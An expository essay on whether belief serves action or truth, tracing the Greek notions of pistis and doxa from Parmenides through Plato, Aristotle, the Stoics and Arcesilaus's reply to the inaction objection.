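# Belief as a guide to action or a representation of truth, and the Greek distinction between pistis and doxa

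## What belief is, what it is for and how it is judged

Belief is the state of taking something to be true. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about its purpose. Some hold that beliefs exist to guide action, others that they exist to represent the truth. The answer affects whether there is anything wrong with a false belief that helps the person who holds it.

A walker comes to a footbridge over a stream, believes that it is sound, and crosses. Her belief represents the bridge as sound, so it can be true or false, and it is false if the planks are rotten. The belief also guides her action. Together with her wish to reach the far bank, it explains why she stepped onto the planks instead of looking for a ford.

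She need not have thought hard about any of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief as the attitude people have, roughly, whenever they regard something as true, and gives ordinary examples, such as believing that one has a head or that there is a coffee mug on the desk. Everyday speech can mislead here, because speakers of English and several other languages often say "I believe that" to mark either a strong, faith-like conviction or doubt (Mandelbaum and Ballarini 2025, *Belief*). The walker would probably say "it's fine", or nothing at all, but she still believes that the bridge is sound.

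A person believes a proposition, which is something that a sentence can express and that can be true or false. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" mean the same, so they express the same proposition. People can take different attitudes to a single proposition. For example, a walker may believe that a bridge is sound, while her heavier companion only hopes that it is.

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Salt has a disposition to dissolve in water, even when it is sitting in a dry cupboard. Many beliefs are similar. An hour before she reaches the stream, a walker is thinking about the weather, but she already believes that the bridge is sound because she crossed it last week. Philosophers call this a standing belief. It becomes an occurrent belief when she sees the bridge and the thought comes to mind.

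A belief explains very little behaviour without a desire, which is the state of wanting something to be so. If two people both believe that a bridge is sound, the one who likes this side of the stream will stay where she is, while the one who wants the bridge gone will try to cut it down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who believes that an action would bring about an outcome she wants, and who has no overriding desire against it, typically forms the intention to act. Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe the belief's role by saying that believing something typically causes a person to behave in a way that would tend to satisfy her desires *if* the belief were true.

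Describing how a belief guides action involves the idea of truth, but the belief guides action in the same way whether or not it is true. A walker who believes a bridge is sound will step onto it just as readily if it is rotten. Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe a placebo design in which researchers give some smokers cigarettes with nicotine and others cigarettes without it, then tell half of each group that their cigarettes contain nicotine and the other half that they do not. Psychologists can then compare the four groups to separate the effect of the belief from the effect of the drug. Mandelbaum and Ballarini cite a 2015 finding by Gu and colleagues that believing one was getting nicotine did more to reduce cravings than getting it.

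Beliefs and desires also differ in how they can go wrong. If the bridge is rotten, the walker's belief is mistaken, and she ought to change it to fit the bridge. Her desire to be on the far bank is not mistaken merely because she is still on the near one. Her position has to change to fit the desire. Philosophers call this difference "direction of fit".

The last term, function, means what a thing is for. A biological trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example closer to belief. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, these lead the bacteria downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. One might say that the magnets have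 the function of indicating where the oxygen-poor water lies. A bar magnet held above the bacteria can send them the wrong way, but their internal magnets still have this function even when they fail to perform it.

### Three questions about one belief

With these terms, we can separate three questions that writers on belief often treat as one. What makes the walker's state a belief? What are beliefs for? By what standard is her belief good or bad?

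Philosophers disagree about what makes a state a belief. Representationalists say that a walker who believes a bridge is sound has stored in her mind a representation of it as sound, ready for use when she reasons and plans. Dispositionalists say that her belief consists in how she is disposed to act and react: she would cross, say yes if her companion asked whether the bridge will hold, and be startled if a plank gave way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the contrast with Rudolfo, an imaginary alien who arrives by spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaves just as his neighbours do. Nobody knows what goes on inside him, but it still seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points. Dispositionalists think this description is correct.

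Functionalists define a belief by its causes as well as its effects. On their view, it is a state that typically arises in certain ways, for instance from looking at a bridge in good light, and typically leads to certain inferences and actions. The name "functionalism" can mislead, because it refers to these typical causes and effects, whereas a state's function in the sense of what it is for may depend on its history. Two creatures could have states with the same causes and effects but different functions in this second sense, because the creatures evolved or learned differently. Normativists claim only that a state is not a belief unless it is in some way defective when it is false, unjustified or incoherent with the believer's other attitudes. This is a necessary condition and not a full account, so a normativist can usually accept one of the other views as well.

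What beliefs are for is a separate question from what they are. Even if everyone agreed that the walker's state is a belief because of how it disposes her to behave, that would not explain why creatures have such states at all. Perhaps her ancestors did better because beliefs got them moving promptly, or perhaps because beliefs kept track of how things stood, with prompt movement as a by-product. We cannot tell which by watching her cross the bridge.

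People judge beliefs by several standards, one of which is truth. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, many philosophers accept that a belief is correct if and only if the believed proposition is true. Another standard is support by evidence, which a true belief can lack and a false belief can have. If the walker trusts the bridge only because her horoscope promised a safe journey, her belief may be true, but it is badly supported. An engineer who inspected the bridge yesterday has excellent support for believing it sound, but his belief is false if a flood loosened the footings overnight. A third standard is how useful the belief is to the person who holds it.

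Beliefs are held to the standard of truth, so a false belief is mistaken, but it is still a belief. Knowledge is stricter, since nobody can know that a bridge is sound unless it is. Imagination is less strict, so someone crossing the bridge can picture it collapsing without being mistaken.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes the claim that belief aims at truth from the claim that true beliefs are valuable. A walker who wants to stay dry has a reason to prefer a true belief about the bridge to a false one, but that reason depends on what she wants. The claim that belief aims at truth is supposed to apply to all beliefs, including those nobody stands to gain from.

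What belief is, what it is for and how it is judged are separate questions, so the same person can answer "action" to one and "truth" to another. She can say that a walker's belief that a bridge is safe *is* the walker's readiness to rely on it, and that this belief is incorrect if the bridge is rotten. She can also say that beliefs evolved to steer behaviour, and still judge them right or wrong by whether they are true. Similarly, the purpose of a nautical chart is to get ships safely into harbour, but a surveyor checks it against the sea floor without waiting to see whether ships arrive safely.

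A person can also consistently hold that belief is for representing the truth and judge a particular belief by its usefulness. A doctor may think that the human capacity for belief exists to get things right, yet judge a frightened patient's hopeful belief by whether it helps the patient get through the week.

The claim that beliefs are for guiding action contradicts the claim that they should be judged by their truth only if what a thing is for settles how it should be judged. That premise is plausible for knives. A knife is for cutting, so a good knife is one that cuts well. If the premise also holds for beliefs, then anyone who says that beliefs are for guiding action must say that a good belief is one that guides action well, whether or not it is true. Those who say that beliefs are for representing the truth often reason similarly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy,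 a common approach holds that belief by its nature aims at truth, and explains the norms of justification and rationality as means to that aim. Someone who rejects the premise can hold one view about what beliefs are for and another about how to judge them.

### Two answers and their apparent conflict

In *The Nature and Purpose of Belief* (2008), the Australian physician Jonathan Leicester writes that "the purpose of belief is to guide action, not to indicate truth." He is describing what beliefs are for, without claiming that truth is irrelevant to how people should believe or that most beliefs are false. In *Belief* (2020), he softens the wording slightly, writing that indicating truth is not the "primary purpose" of belief. He also grants that what people believe is often true, as one would expect of something that guides effective action.

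The rival answer is that belief aims at truth, a phrase the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the philosopher Bernard Williams in 1973. "Aims" can mean several things. Some philosophers mean a goal of the believer, who accepts a proposition with the purpose of getting it right. Others mean a function of the systems that form and revise beliefs. Still others treat the word as a metaphor for a norm, by which a belief is correct if true and incorrect if false.

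How far this contradicts Leicester depends on what role truth is supposed to play in belief. If truth is supposed to be the main function of belief, the two positions cannot both be right. If it is supposed to be the norm for belief, they can both be right, provided that the function of belief does not determine its norm. If it is supposed to be the goal of belief, it is harder to say whether they conflict, because a walker may sincerely want a true belief about the bridge even if her capacity to form beliefs exists for some other reason. So much of the disagreement, though not all of it, may be between people who are answering different questions.

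The two answers seem to conflict because a belief can serve action without being true. Suppose the bridge will hold at most three people, but the walker, who is afraid of heights, believes it would hold a lorry. Her false belief keeps her legs steady, and she gets across. A more accurate estimate might have left her clinging to the handrail halfway. Leicester speculates that wishful beliefs are sometimes useful enough to justify their inaccuracy, and this would be a small example.

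Suppose the walker then rests on the far side, counts the bolts in the handrail and comes to believe, correctly, that there are 212. Nothing she will ever do depends on this belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case, an American homebody who believes that there is at least one church in Nice. The belief about the bolts is idle, so her belief about the lorry is better if beliefs are judged by how well they serve action. If they are judged by truth, the belief about the lorry is a mistake that happened to turn out well, and the belief about the bolts has no fault.

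True beliefs can lead people astray. A walker might be right that a bridge is sound but wrong that the path beyond it leads to her village, so her true belief helps to carry her away from home. It would be odd to fault her belief about the bridge for this. Beliefs guide action together with other beliefs and desires, so the success or failure of a single action is usually poor evidence about any one of them. "A belief that guides action well" could therefore mean one that led to a good result on this occasion, or one of a kind that tends to do so across the situations people usually meet. A belief may pass one of these tests and fail the other.

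In the original case, the bridge is sound, the walker believes that it is, and she gets across because she is right. Her belief is good on both accounts, so we cannot use cases like hers, which are very common, to decide between them.

The Greek distinction between *pistis* and *doxa* does not match the one between belief as a guide to action and belief as a representation of truth. *Pistis* means trust or conviction, and also whatever earns trust, such as a pledge or a proof. *Doxa* means opinion, comes from the verb "to seem", and is usually contrasted with knowledge and ranked below it. Plato treats *pistis* as a kind of *doxa* in one passage, and *doxa* can also guide action. The Rebus Community's *Epistemic Value, Duty, and Virtue* recounts that in Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates and Meno agree that a man with a true opinion about the road to Larissa is no worse a guide than a man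 who knows it.

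## Pistis and doxa from Parmenides to Plato

*Pistis* meant trust between people long before Plato used it for a kind of belief. The early Greek poet Hesiod advises his reader to fix a friend's wage in advance, and to get a witness even when dealing with his own brother, because trust and mistrust have both ruined men. Theognis, a later poet, complains of treacherous people who have no *pistis* in their deeds. In both lines *pistis* could mean trust or the thing that earns it, and Greek writers continued to use it for both. The historian Herodotus describes a people who exchange *pisteis* (the plural), pledges that should produce trust, by drinking from each other's hands. Jessica Moss collects these passages in *Plato on Pistis* and compares *pistis* to the English word "assurance", which can mean what one person gives or what the other then feels.

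By the fifth and fourth centuries BC, Athenian orators could also use *pistis* to mean proof. Antiphon speaks of witnesses who offer the clearest *pistis*, and Isocrates counts signs and probabilities as kinds of it. Isocrates also remarks that people deliberate with the same *pisteis* that they use to persuade others. A proof supports conviction much as a pledge supports trust. A litigant who brings a witness to a loan, like the man who holds out his hand for another to drink from, offers something that should settle the other person's doubts.

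The noun *pistis* comes from the verb *peithō*, "to persuade". According to *Πίστις is said in many ways* (Di Piazza and Marian, 2023), the verb covered persuasion by any means, including prayers, force and money, and its other forms could mean "to obey" or "to trust". Plato later wanted to distinguish between the ways people come to be convinced, but the paper adds that this family of words marks no strong difference between them.

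Parmenides, a philosopher of the early fifth century BC, used both words in a line of verse about the *doxai*, or opinions, of mortals, "in which there is no true *pistis*". Scholars disagree about what *pistis* means here. Some translate it as "assurance" or "evidence", so that the opinions have no reliable support. Others translate it as "conviction", so that the people who hold the opinions are not truly convinced. Later, Parmenides writes that true *pistis* has pushed coming-to-be and perishing far away from what exists, and there the word seems more likely to mean the force of an argument than a feeling of confidence. On either translation, he associates *pistis* with truth and denies it to *doxa*. Plato, however, did not use the two words as opposites.

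### How things seem

A Greek speaker could express an opinion by saying "it seems to me", using *dokein*, the verb from which *doxa* derives. The noun could mean a thing's appearance, a person's reputation, or an observer's opinion. In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates says that, if he should trust his own mind, pleasure has dropped below third place in a ranking of good things. Protarchus replies that it seems so to him too. They agree about pleasure's rank, though Socrates speaks of trust and Protarchus of seeming.

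Moss emphasizes this verb in her book *Plato's Epistemology* (2021). According to Jan Szaif's review of the book, she argues that *doxa* is a response to how things seem, and that a thing can vividly strike people as being a certain way without really being that way. On this view, the objects of *doxa* are appearances, which lie somewhere between true reality and mere illusion. Szaif doubts that being and seeming can be separated so cleanly. A picture of a bed is not a bed, but it really is a picture, so the same object can seem to be one thing and really be another.

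In the *Theaetetus* Plato describes *doxa* as something a person arrives at. Socrates says that when the soul thinks, it converses with itself, asking and answering questions, affirming and denying. Its *doxa* is the answer it settles on, whether slowly or in a sudden leap, once it no longer disagrees with itself. *The Birth of Belief* (Moss and Schwab, 2019) translates the passage as saying that a *doxa* is said "not to another nor with voice, but silently to oneself". For example, a traveller at a fork might ask himself which road goes to the next town. The left road may have looked right to him from the start, but on this account he has a *doxa* only once he has affirmed that it is the right one.

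### The Divided Line

In Book VI of *The Republic*, Socrates describes a line divided into four sections, each standing for a kind of object and the state of mind that goes with it. The upper half is for what only the intellect can grasp, above all the Forms. These are unchanging originals, such as Beauty itself, which particular beautiful things resemble. The lower half is for what people can see. Socrates adds that each state of mind has as much clarity as its objects have truth.

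| State of mind | Common translations | What it deals with |
|---|---|---|
| *epistēmē* or *noēsis* | knowledge, understanding | the Forms |
| *dianoia* | thought | what mathematicians study with the help of diagrams |
| *pistis* | belief, faith, conviction | animals, plants and manufactured things |
| *eikasia* | imagining, conjecture | the shadows and reflections of those things |

When Socrates returns to the line in Book VII, he says that *pistis* and *eikasia* together are *doxa*. *Pistis* is therefore a kind of *doxa*, not its opposite. It is the better of the two kinds because it is clearer and deals with truer objects. On the simplest reading, a man who looks at a horse and takes it to be a horse has *pistis*, and a man who sees only its reflection in a pond has *eikasia*.

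Plato says very little more about *pistis* here, even in the allegory of the cave, whose stages Socrates tells his listeners to match to the sections of the line. The prisoners, who sit in chains and watch shadows on a wall, correspond to *eikasia*. *Pistis* should then be the state of a prisoner who has turned round and can look steadily at the puppets that cast the shadows. But Plato describes only the turning round, when the freed prisoner is in pain and too dazzled to see the puppets, and moves on to the next stage without saying what happens when the prisoner's eyes adjust.

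### The flute-maker and the orator

Book X is more informative. A flute-player knows from experience which flutes play well. He tells the flute-maker about them and what kind to make, and the maker trusts him and makes them. Socrates says that the player has knowledge, while the maker has correct *pistis* about what is good and bad in a flute, because he keeps company with someone who knows and has to listen to him. Socrates then asks whether a painter of such things has knowledge from using what he paints, or correct *doxa* from taking orders from someone who knows. The second description fits the flute-maker exactly, so Plato seems content to call the maker's state either *pistis* or *doxa*.

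The flute maker's belief about which flutes are good guides his work and is also true, but its quality depends on whom he trusts. If the player misled him, he would go to work just as readily, and his skill at boring holes would not reveal the mistake.

In the *Gorgias*, Plato turns to people who trust an orator. Socrates asks Gorgias, a famous teacher of rhetoric, what rhetoric does to an audience. They agree that *pistis* can be true or false but knowledge cannot be false, so the two are not the same. Yet people who have learned something and people who merely believe it have both been persuaded. Socrates infers that there are two kinds of persuasion, one that produces *pistis* without knowledge and one that produces knowledge.

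Suppose a jury believes a defendant was at the harbour on the night of a theft because a skilled orator said so. The jurors may be right, but the same speech would have convinced them if he had been at home. A pupil who has learned a theorem in geometry is better off, because nobody can know a false theorem. This argument establishes that *pistis* is not knowledge, but it doesn't settle how reliable *pistis* is. The flute-maker, for example, makes good flutes without having knowledge.

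### Moss on trusting an informant

Plato used *pistis*, a word for trust, to name a kind of opinion. This is a little odd, because other words for opinion were already in common use and, according to Moss, no earlier author had unambiguously used the noun *pistis* for a belief. She thinks he chose it because the beliefs he had in mind come from trusting what an informant says.

Her argument starts from the fact that people usually trust someone in a particular role. Herodotus writes that Arion, who wanted to sail to Italy and Sicily, trusted nobody more than the Corinthians and so hired a Corinthian ship. He trusted them to get him there safely, but not necessarily to do other things well.

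People can also be trusted in the role of informant. Herodotus uses the same verb, *pisteuō*, when he writes that the Greeks did not trust certain people although they were telling the truth. "Did not believe them" would be an equally good translation because, as Moss explains, to trust an informant as an informant is simply to believe him.

Greek authors also use this verb for trusting claims. A character in Sophocles urges another to trust both the gods and his words, apparently using the verb in the same sense for both. Thucydides says that it is hard to trust every piece of evidence about early times, because people pass on hearsay without testing it. For example, most Athenians wrongly think Hipparchus was tyrant when he was assassinated. Moss reasons that to trust a thing is to trust it to do its job well, as a driver who trusts her brakes trusts them to stop the car. The job of a claim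 is to represent how things are, and a claim that does this well is true. So a person who trusts a claim takes it to be true, and therefore relies on it when she judges and acts. Moss says this is a good account of what it is to believe a claim.

On Moss's account, trusting a claim involves both taking it to be true and, as a result, relying on it in action. This matters for the dispute over whether beliefs are for guiding action or representing truth.

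In the *Phaedo*, Plato compares trust in people with trust in arguments. Socrates describes a man who trusts people without any skill in judging them. They let him down again and again, and he ends up hating everyone. Someone who trusts arguments in the same unskilled way keeps deciding afterwards that they were false, and ends up thinking that no argument is sound.

Moss explains belief by starting from trust rather than persuasion, although the word *pistis* is etymologically linked to persuasion and an earlier scholar, Alexander Mourelatos, treated the two together. She objects that to persuade someone is to make him believe something, so explaining belief in terms of persuasion would be circular. Trust avoids this problem because it need not involve a claim, as when a person trusts a ship's crew or a set of brakes.

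Apart from the Divided Line, Moss finds three clear cases where Plato uses the noun *pistis* for a belief, and each involves an informant and a claim. The first two are the flute-maker and the orator's audience. In the third, from the *Timaeus*, the world's soul silently tells itself about perceptible things, and stable and true *doxai* and *pisteis* result. She infers that *pistis* on the Divided Line is also belief that rests on trust in testimony, probably the testimony of experts. The soldiers of Plato's ideal city fit this pattern, although he does not use the word *pistis* for them. They have the right *doxa* about what to fear because they obey the laws.

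Other scholars, as Moss reports them, understand the Line differently. Julia Annas takes *pistis* there to be everyday belief, which suits objects as familiar as plants and furniture. But Socrates says that the prisoners in the cave, who see only shadows, are "like us". If he means this, most people are still in *eikasia* and have not reached *pistis*. David Reeve describes *pistis* as folk-wisdom, which people gain through training in a craft or in music and gymnastics. Damien Storey argues that it is stable and sensitive to the difference between appearance and reality, and that in ethical matters it requires an upbringing like the one Plato gives the guardians of his city. Moss's proposal is easy to combine with Reeve's and Storey's, because apprentices and young guardians learn a good deal by trusting what they are told. But Reeve or Storey could accept this and still say that the training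 is what matters, and that trust is only part of how it works.

Moss's case is weakest for the Line itself. She admits that Plato mentions no informant, report or act of persuasion there. He mentions visible objects, and a person hardly needs testimony to believe that there is a horse in front of him. Moss answers by returning to the flute-maker, who listens to the player and makes a real flute, whereas the painter produces only an image of one. Trust in someone who knows might therefore turn people's attention from images to originals.

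Moss also raises the possibility that the informants on the Line are the senses. This has some precedent in Democritus, who had the senses complain that the mind takes its *pisteis* from them and then overthrows them. But the prisoners who see shadows also believe what they see. Trust in the senses would therefore not separate *pistis* from *eikasia*, so she needs the informant to be an expert.

Three passages are also not many to generalise from. In the *Timaeus* the soul is its own informant, and Moss allows that Plato may be using *pistis* there and in the *Gorgias* as a synonym for *doxa*. Book VI of the *Republic* contains a possible counterexample, where Socrates says that the soul has no stable *pistis* about the Good. Translators often write "belief" here, and Socrates mentions no informant. Moss argues that the word means "assurance" in this sentence, partly because Herodotus uses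 the same Greek phrase for exchanging pledges. Her account is convincing for the flute-maker, where Plato makes clear who is listening to whom. For the Line it is a reasonable conjecture, and she presents it as only the beginning of a sketch.

### The road to Larissa

Plato's best-known example of an opinion that guides action, the true opinion about the road to Larissa in the *Meno*, is a *doxa*. The man who holds it has never been to the town, and Socrates considers him as good a guide as someone who knows the way, but only as long as his opinion is right.

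Later in the dialogue, Socrates adds that only true opinion and knowledge guide people rightly, since chance outcomes do not come from human guidance. For example, a man who reaches Larissa by tossing a coin at every fork has not guided anyone there.

In the *Meno*, Socrates explains what knowledge adds if true opinion is enough to guide action. He compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose works were supposedly so lifelike that they would run away unless tied down. True opinions do nothing but good while they stay, he says, but they soon escape from a man's mind unless he ties them down by working out the reason why. They then become knowledge and remain in place.

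Suppose a confident stranger stops both guides at a fork and tells them that Larissa is the other way. The guide who has only a true opinion may well give in and lead people astray from then on, while the guide who knows the road can explain why the stranger is wrong. If nobody challenges them, the guide with knowledge reaches Larissa no sooner than the other, but he is more likely to be right the next time and to stay right when someone argues with him.

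The example does not quite match the explanation. The untravelled guide lacks a trip to Larissa, and walking a road is not the same as working out the reason for something. Szaif suggests that such examples may be only analogies. The man who has been to Larissa would then illustrate the idea that knowledge requires direct contact with its object.

Plato also does not say where the untravelled guide got his opinion. If the guide heard it from someone who had made the trip, he is in the same position as the flute-maker, and Moss could call his *doxa* a case of *pistis*. If he guessed correctly, he has a true *doxa* but presumably no *pistis*. Either way, he is an equally good guide as long as he does not change his mind.

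### Whether doxa is belief

Moss and Schwab argue against the common translation of *doxa* as "belief." If belief is simply taking something to be true, people believe what they know. But Plato and Aristotle usually write as though *doxa* and knowledge exclude each other. Plato compares having *doxa* to dreaming and having knowledge to being awake. Aristotle says outright that a person cannot have a *doxa* about something and know it at the same time.

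Moss and Schwab also appeal to what *doxa* is about. In Book V of the *Republic*, Socrates and Glaucon agree that the same thing cannot be an object of both knowledge and *doxa*. Plato then connects knowledge with the Forms and *doxa* with perceptible things. It would be bizarre to say this about belief, since a philosopher who knows the Form of Beauty surely takes it to be true that Beauty is always beautiful, and so has a belief about the Form. Moss and Schwab conclude that *doxa* is closer to mere opinion, which is taking something to be so without adequate grounds. They find the general notion of belief in Aristotle instead, under the name *hupolēpsis*.

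Gail Fine defends the traditional translation of *doxa* as "belief" in Leigh's collection *Themes in Plato, Aristotle, and Hellenistic Philosophy* (2021). She thinks *doxa* means taking something to be true, and that Plato often applies the word to people who happen to fall short of knowledge. Similarly, English speakers say "I don't believe it's raining, I know it is", but this does not show that "believe" means believing without knowing, since people also say "It's not raining, it's pouring" when they think it is raining.

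Most of Fine's evidence comes from the *Phaedo*, which Moss and Schwab do not discuss. Genuine philosophers in that dialogue have a *doxa* that includes claims about the Forms, so *doxa* cannot be only about what people perceive. In one passage that seems to contradict this, Plato calls what the philosopher contemplates *adoxaston*, "not an object of *doxa*". Fine replies that Plato is describing someone who already knows the Forms and therefore no longer has mere opinions about them. Similarly, Szaif notes that Socrates implies in Book VI of the *Republic* that he has only *doxa* about the Form of the Good.

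Fine and her opponents also disagree about the statues of Daedalus. She thinks Socrates is defining knowledge as true *doxa* that someone has tied down. Moss and Schwab stress that true *doxai* "become" knowledge, which suggests that they stop being *doxai*. The verb fits either reading, since a caterpillar that becomes a butterfly is no longer a caterpillar, but a citizen who becomes mayor is still a citizen. The comparison with statues slightly favours Fine, because a statue is still a statue after someone has tied it down. But Socrates goes straight on to contrast true *doxa* with knowledge, which favours Moss and Schwab.

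Moss and Schwab concede that Plato may come closer to the general notion of belief in the *Theaetetus*, where *doxa* is silent speech. They still hesitate because many beliefs, perhaps including the walker's standing belief that her bridge is sound, do not begin with a question. Fine would treat this as a disagreement about what belief involves. Two people can both be talking about taking things to be true and still disagree about whether a believer must have considered the matter.

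Moss and Schwab seem to have the better reading of Book V of the *Republic*, because it is hard to see why anyone would give belief in general its own set of objects. Fine's examples suggest that Plato did not use *doxa* this way everywhere. "Opinion" is the safer translation, since it fits the passages in which *doxa* falls short of knowledge and leaves its meaning open in the others.

In Plato's clearest uses of *pistis* for a belief, a person has accepted someone else's word, while he usually uses *doxa* for a state that ranks below knowledge. The flute-maker's belief about flutes fits both descriptions. Plato does not say that *pistis* is for guiding action and *doxa* for representing the truth. That is a modern interpretation, and it fits his examples badly, because the opinion that gets a traveller to Larissa is a *doxa*, and the flute-maker's *pistis* is correct as well as useful.

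## Conviction, assent and acting without belief

Plato made *pistis* a kind of *doxa*, but for his pupil Aristotle it is something that comes with every *doxa*. He says so in *On the Soul*, often cited by its Latin title *De anima*, while arguing that opinion differs from *phantasia*, or imagination. *Phantasia* covers mental pictures and also the way things look to a person, whether or not he goes along with it. Animals have it too, so Aristotle needs to explain why an appearance is not already an opinion. His argument, which Moss and Schwab translate from Book III, chapter 3, runs roughly as follows:

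1. Everyone who has a *doxa* has *pistis*, or conviction.
2. Everyone who has conviction has been persuaded.
3. Nobody can be persuaded without reason (*logos*).
4. Beasts lack reason, so they have no *doxa*.
5. Some beasts have imagination, so imagination is not *doxa*.

The first premise is plausible. If a traveller says that Larissa is to the left but that he is not at all convinced of it, he seems to have taken back his opinion. The conviction need not be strong. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* Aristotle allows that some people hold opinions weakly and with doubts, while others are as sure of their opinions as people are of what they know.

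The second premise fits a jury that has just heard a speech better than it fits a man who looks out of the window and sees rain, since nobody else has persuaded him. Perhaps he persuades himself, like the soul in Plato's *Theaetetus* that asks and answers its own questions, but Aristotle doesn't explain this step. The third premise needs a narrow sense of "persuade", so Aristotle must mean persuasion by giving reasons. The Greek verb often had a broader sense, in which a man can persuade a dog with a piece of meat.

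Aristotle does not seem to have held the fourth premise throughout his career. Moss and Schwab note that in the *Eudemian Ethics* he says animals can have *doxa*, although they cannot deliberate.

English readers can easily miss the role of conviction here. J. A. Smith's older translation of Aristotle's *On the Soul* uses "opinion" for *doxa* and "belief" for *pistis*, so opinion "involves belief". It reserves "conviction" for the state of having been persuaded.

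### Painted lions and the size of the sun

Aristotle gives two further reasons for separating *doxa* from imagination. The first is that people can picture whatever they like, but *doxa* is not up to them, because it must be either true or false. Moss and Schwab read him as saying that a person who has a *doxa* takes its content to be true, which nobody can do just by wishing. They compare this with Bernard Williams's modern argument that people cannot believe at will. They prefer this reading to one on which Aristotle means only that every *doxa* has a truth value. That would be a poor argument, since he thinks imagination can be true or false too.

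The second reason concerns fear. When people form the opinion that something terrible is at hand, they are affected immediately, but when they only imagine it, they are like people looking at terrible things in a painting. A man can go on eating his breakfast while he pictures a lion in his garden, but he will stop if he comes to think one is there.

Aristotle also describes a case in which appearance and conviction conflict. The sun looks a foot wide even to someone who is convinced that it is larger than the inhabited part of the earth, and this false appearance does not make him doubt his conviction.

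In the example of the sun, Aristotle uses *hupolēpsis* for what the person is convinced of. Earlier in the chapter he lists knowledge, *doxa*, practical wisdom and their opposites as varieties of *hupolēpsis*. Moss and Schwab take this to be his word for belief in general. A geometer who knows a theorem and a juror who has an opinion about a theft both have a *hupolēpsis*, but only the juror has a *doxa*. Moss and Schwab point out that Aristotle sets out to distinguish imagination from *hupolēpsis*, yet argues by describing *doxa*. His argument works only if the features he mentions, such as conviction, belong to every kind of *hupolēpsis*.

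Ian McCready-Flora takes the rival view that *doxa* itself should be translated as "belief". A chapter on belief in his dissertation, *Belief and Rational Cognition in Aristotle*, discusses the lines about what is up to us. Moss and Schwab report him as arguing that *hupolēpsis* is too broad to be belief because it need not involve any commitment. He cites the *Topics*, where Aristotle says that a person can have the same *hupolēpsis* with or without *pistis*. Moss and Schwab reply that *pistis* there means strong conviction, since Aristotle goes on to describe it as strong *hupolēpsis*. A person could lack strong conviction and still have a weak conviction.

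This reply is reasonable, though it requires *pistis* to mean different things in different works. The list of varieties gives Moss and Schwab firmer support. If *doxa* were belief in general, it would be odd to list it beside knowledge as a separate kind of the same thing. On either translation, a person who has a *doxa* is convinced of something, and an appearance alone does not convince him.

### The Stoics on assent

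Aristotle also thought that people show what they believe by what they do. In the *Metaphysics* he says that someone who claims to believe nothing would be no better than a plant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* (2010), his point is partly that people reveal that they have beliefs when they pursue some things and avoid others. But beasts also pursue and avoid things, and he denies that they have conviction. So pursuit cannot always be a sign of belief, and he needs a further reason to treat it as one in human beings.

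The Stoics, whose school Zeno founded around 300 BC, had such a reason. They held that human action has a stage that animal movement lacks. Suppose a thirsty woman sees a jug of water. First she has an impression (*phantasia*, Aristotle's word) that drinking is appropriate for her. Next she assents to the impression, accepting it as true. Her assent produces an impulse to drink, and she drinks unless something outside her prevents it.

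An animal goes from impression to impulse without assent. *Las respuestas académicas a la objeción de apraxia* (Pineda-Pérez, 2018) quotes a Stoic account of a spider that has an impression of weaving and then an impulse to weave. Human beings can examine an impression and reject it, and the Stoics thought this is why people deserve praise and blame for what they do.

The Stoics therefore said that assent is up to us, whereas Aristotle had said that *doxa* is not. Someone could accept both claims. Aristotle denies that people can take something to be true at will, as they can picture it at will, while the Stoics say that people can refuse assent to an impression that does not warrant it.

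The Stoics used *doxa* for a defective kind of assent. A person has a *doxa* if she assents weakly, or if she assents to an impression that is not "cognitive". A cognitive impression represents its object exactly and makes it clear that it does so. Nearly everyone has *doxai*, but the Stoic sage assents only to cognitive impressions, so he has none, and everything he takes to be true is knowledge.

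Arcesilaus, who became head of Plato's Academy in the 260s BC and turned it towards scepticism, used this ideal against the Stoics. He argued that for any impression that seems cognitive, there could be a false one indistinguishable from it. An impression of one egg, for example, may be just like an impression of another. If there are no cognitive impressions, anyone who follows the Stoics' advice should never assent to anything.

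### The inaction objection

The Stoics answered that nobody could live like that. Their objection came to be known by the Greek word for inaction, *apraxia*, and relies on their theory of action:

1. A person acts only if she assents to an impression.
2. To assent to an impression is to believe what it presents.
3. The sceptic never assents to anything.
4. Therefore, the sceptic cannot act.

The conclusion follows from the first and third premises. The second premise connects the argument to belief. Together with the first, it implies that every human action rests on a belief, so the objection also applies to sceptics who say that they live without beliefs but do not claim to live without assent.

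Sceptics ate, taught and crossed the road, and their opponents argued that they abandoned their scepticism whenever they acted. Vogt (2010), in *Scepticism and action*, calls this perhaps the best-known ancient argument against scepticism. Pineda-Pérez distinguishes it from a second version, which holds that a sceptic might be able to move but could not rationally choose what to do, because he has no cognitive impressions to guide him. Arcesilaus and his successor Carneades each answered both versions.

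### Arcesilaus on impulse and the reasonable

Arcesilaus denies the first premise. Plutarch preserves the reply in *Adversus Coloten*, a work against the Epicurean philosopher Colotes. He says the soul has three movements: impression, impulse and assent. Nobody can get rid of impressions, because contact with things produces them. When something appears suited to a person's nature, an impulse towards it arises at once, as a weight tips a scale. An action therefore needs only an impression and an impulse, and a person who withholds assent still has both. Plutarch adds that pleasure seems good to such a person too, since he is also made of flesh and blood.

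The Stoics could hardly call action without assent impossible, because that was how they explained the behaviour of animals, but they denied that human beings act this way. Chrysippus and Antipater, two later heads of the school, dismissed human impulse without assent as a fiction. They also had a serious worry about responsibility. If impressions move people to act without their assent, people no more choose what they do than a spider chooses to weave, and it makes little sense to praise or blame them. But even if the sceptic's actions are not up to him, he still acts, which was Arcesilaus's main point.

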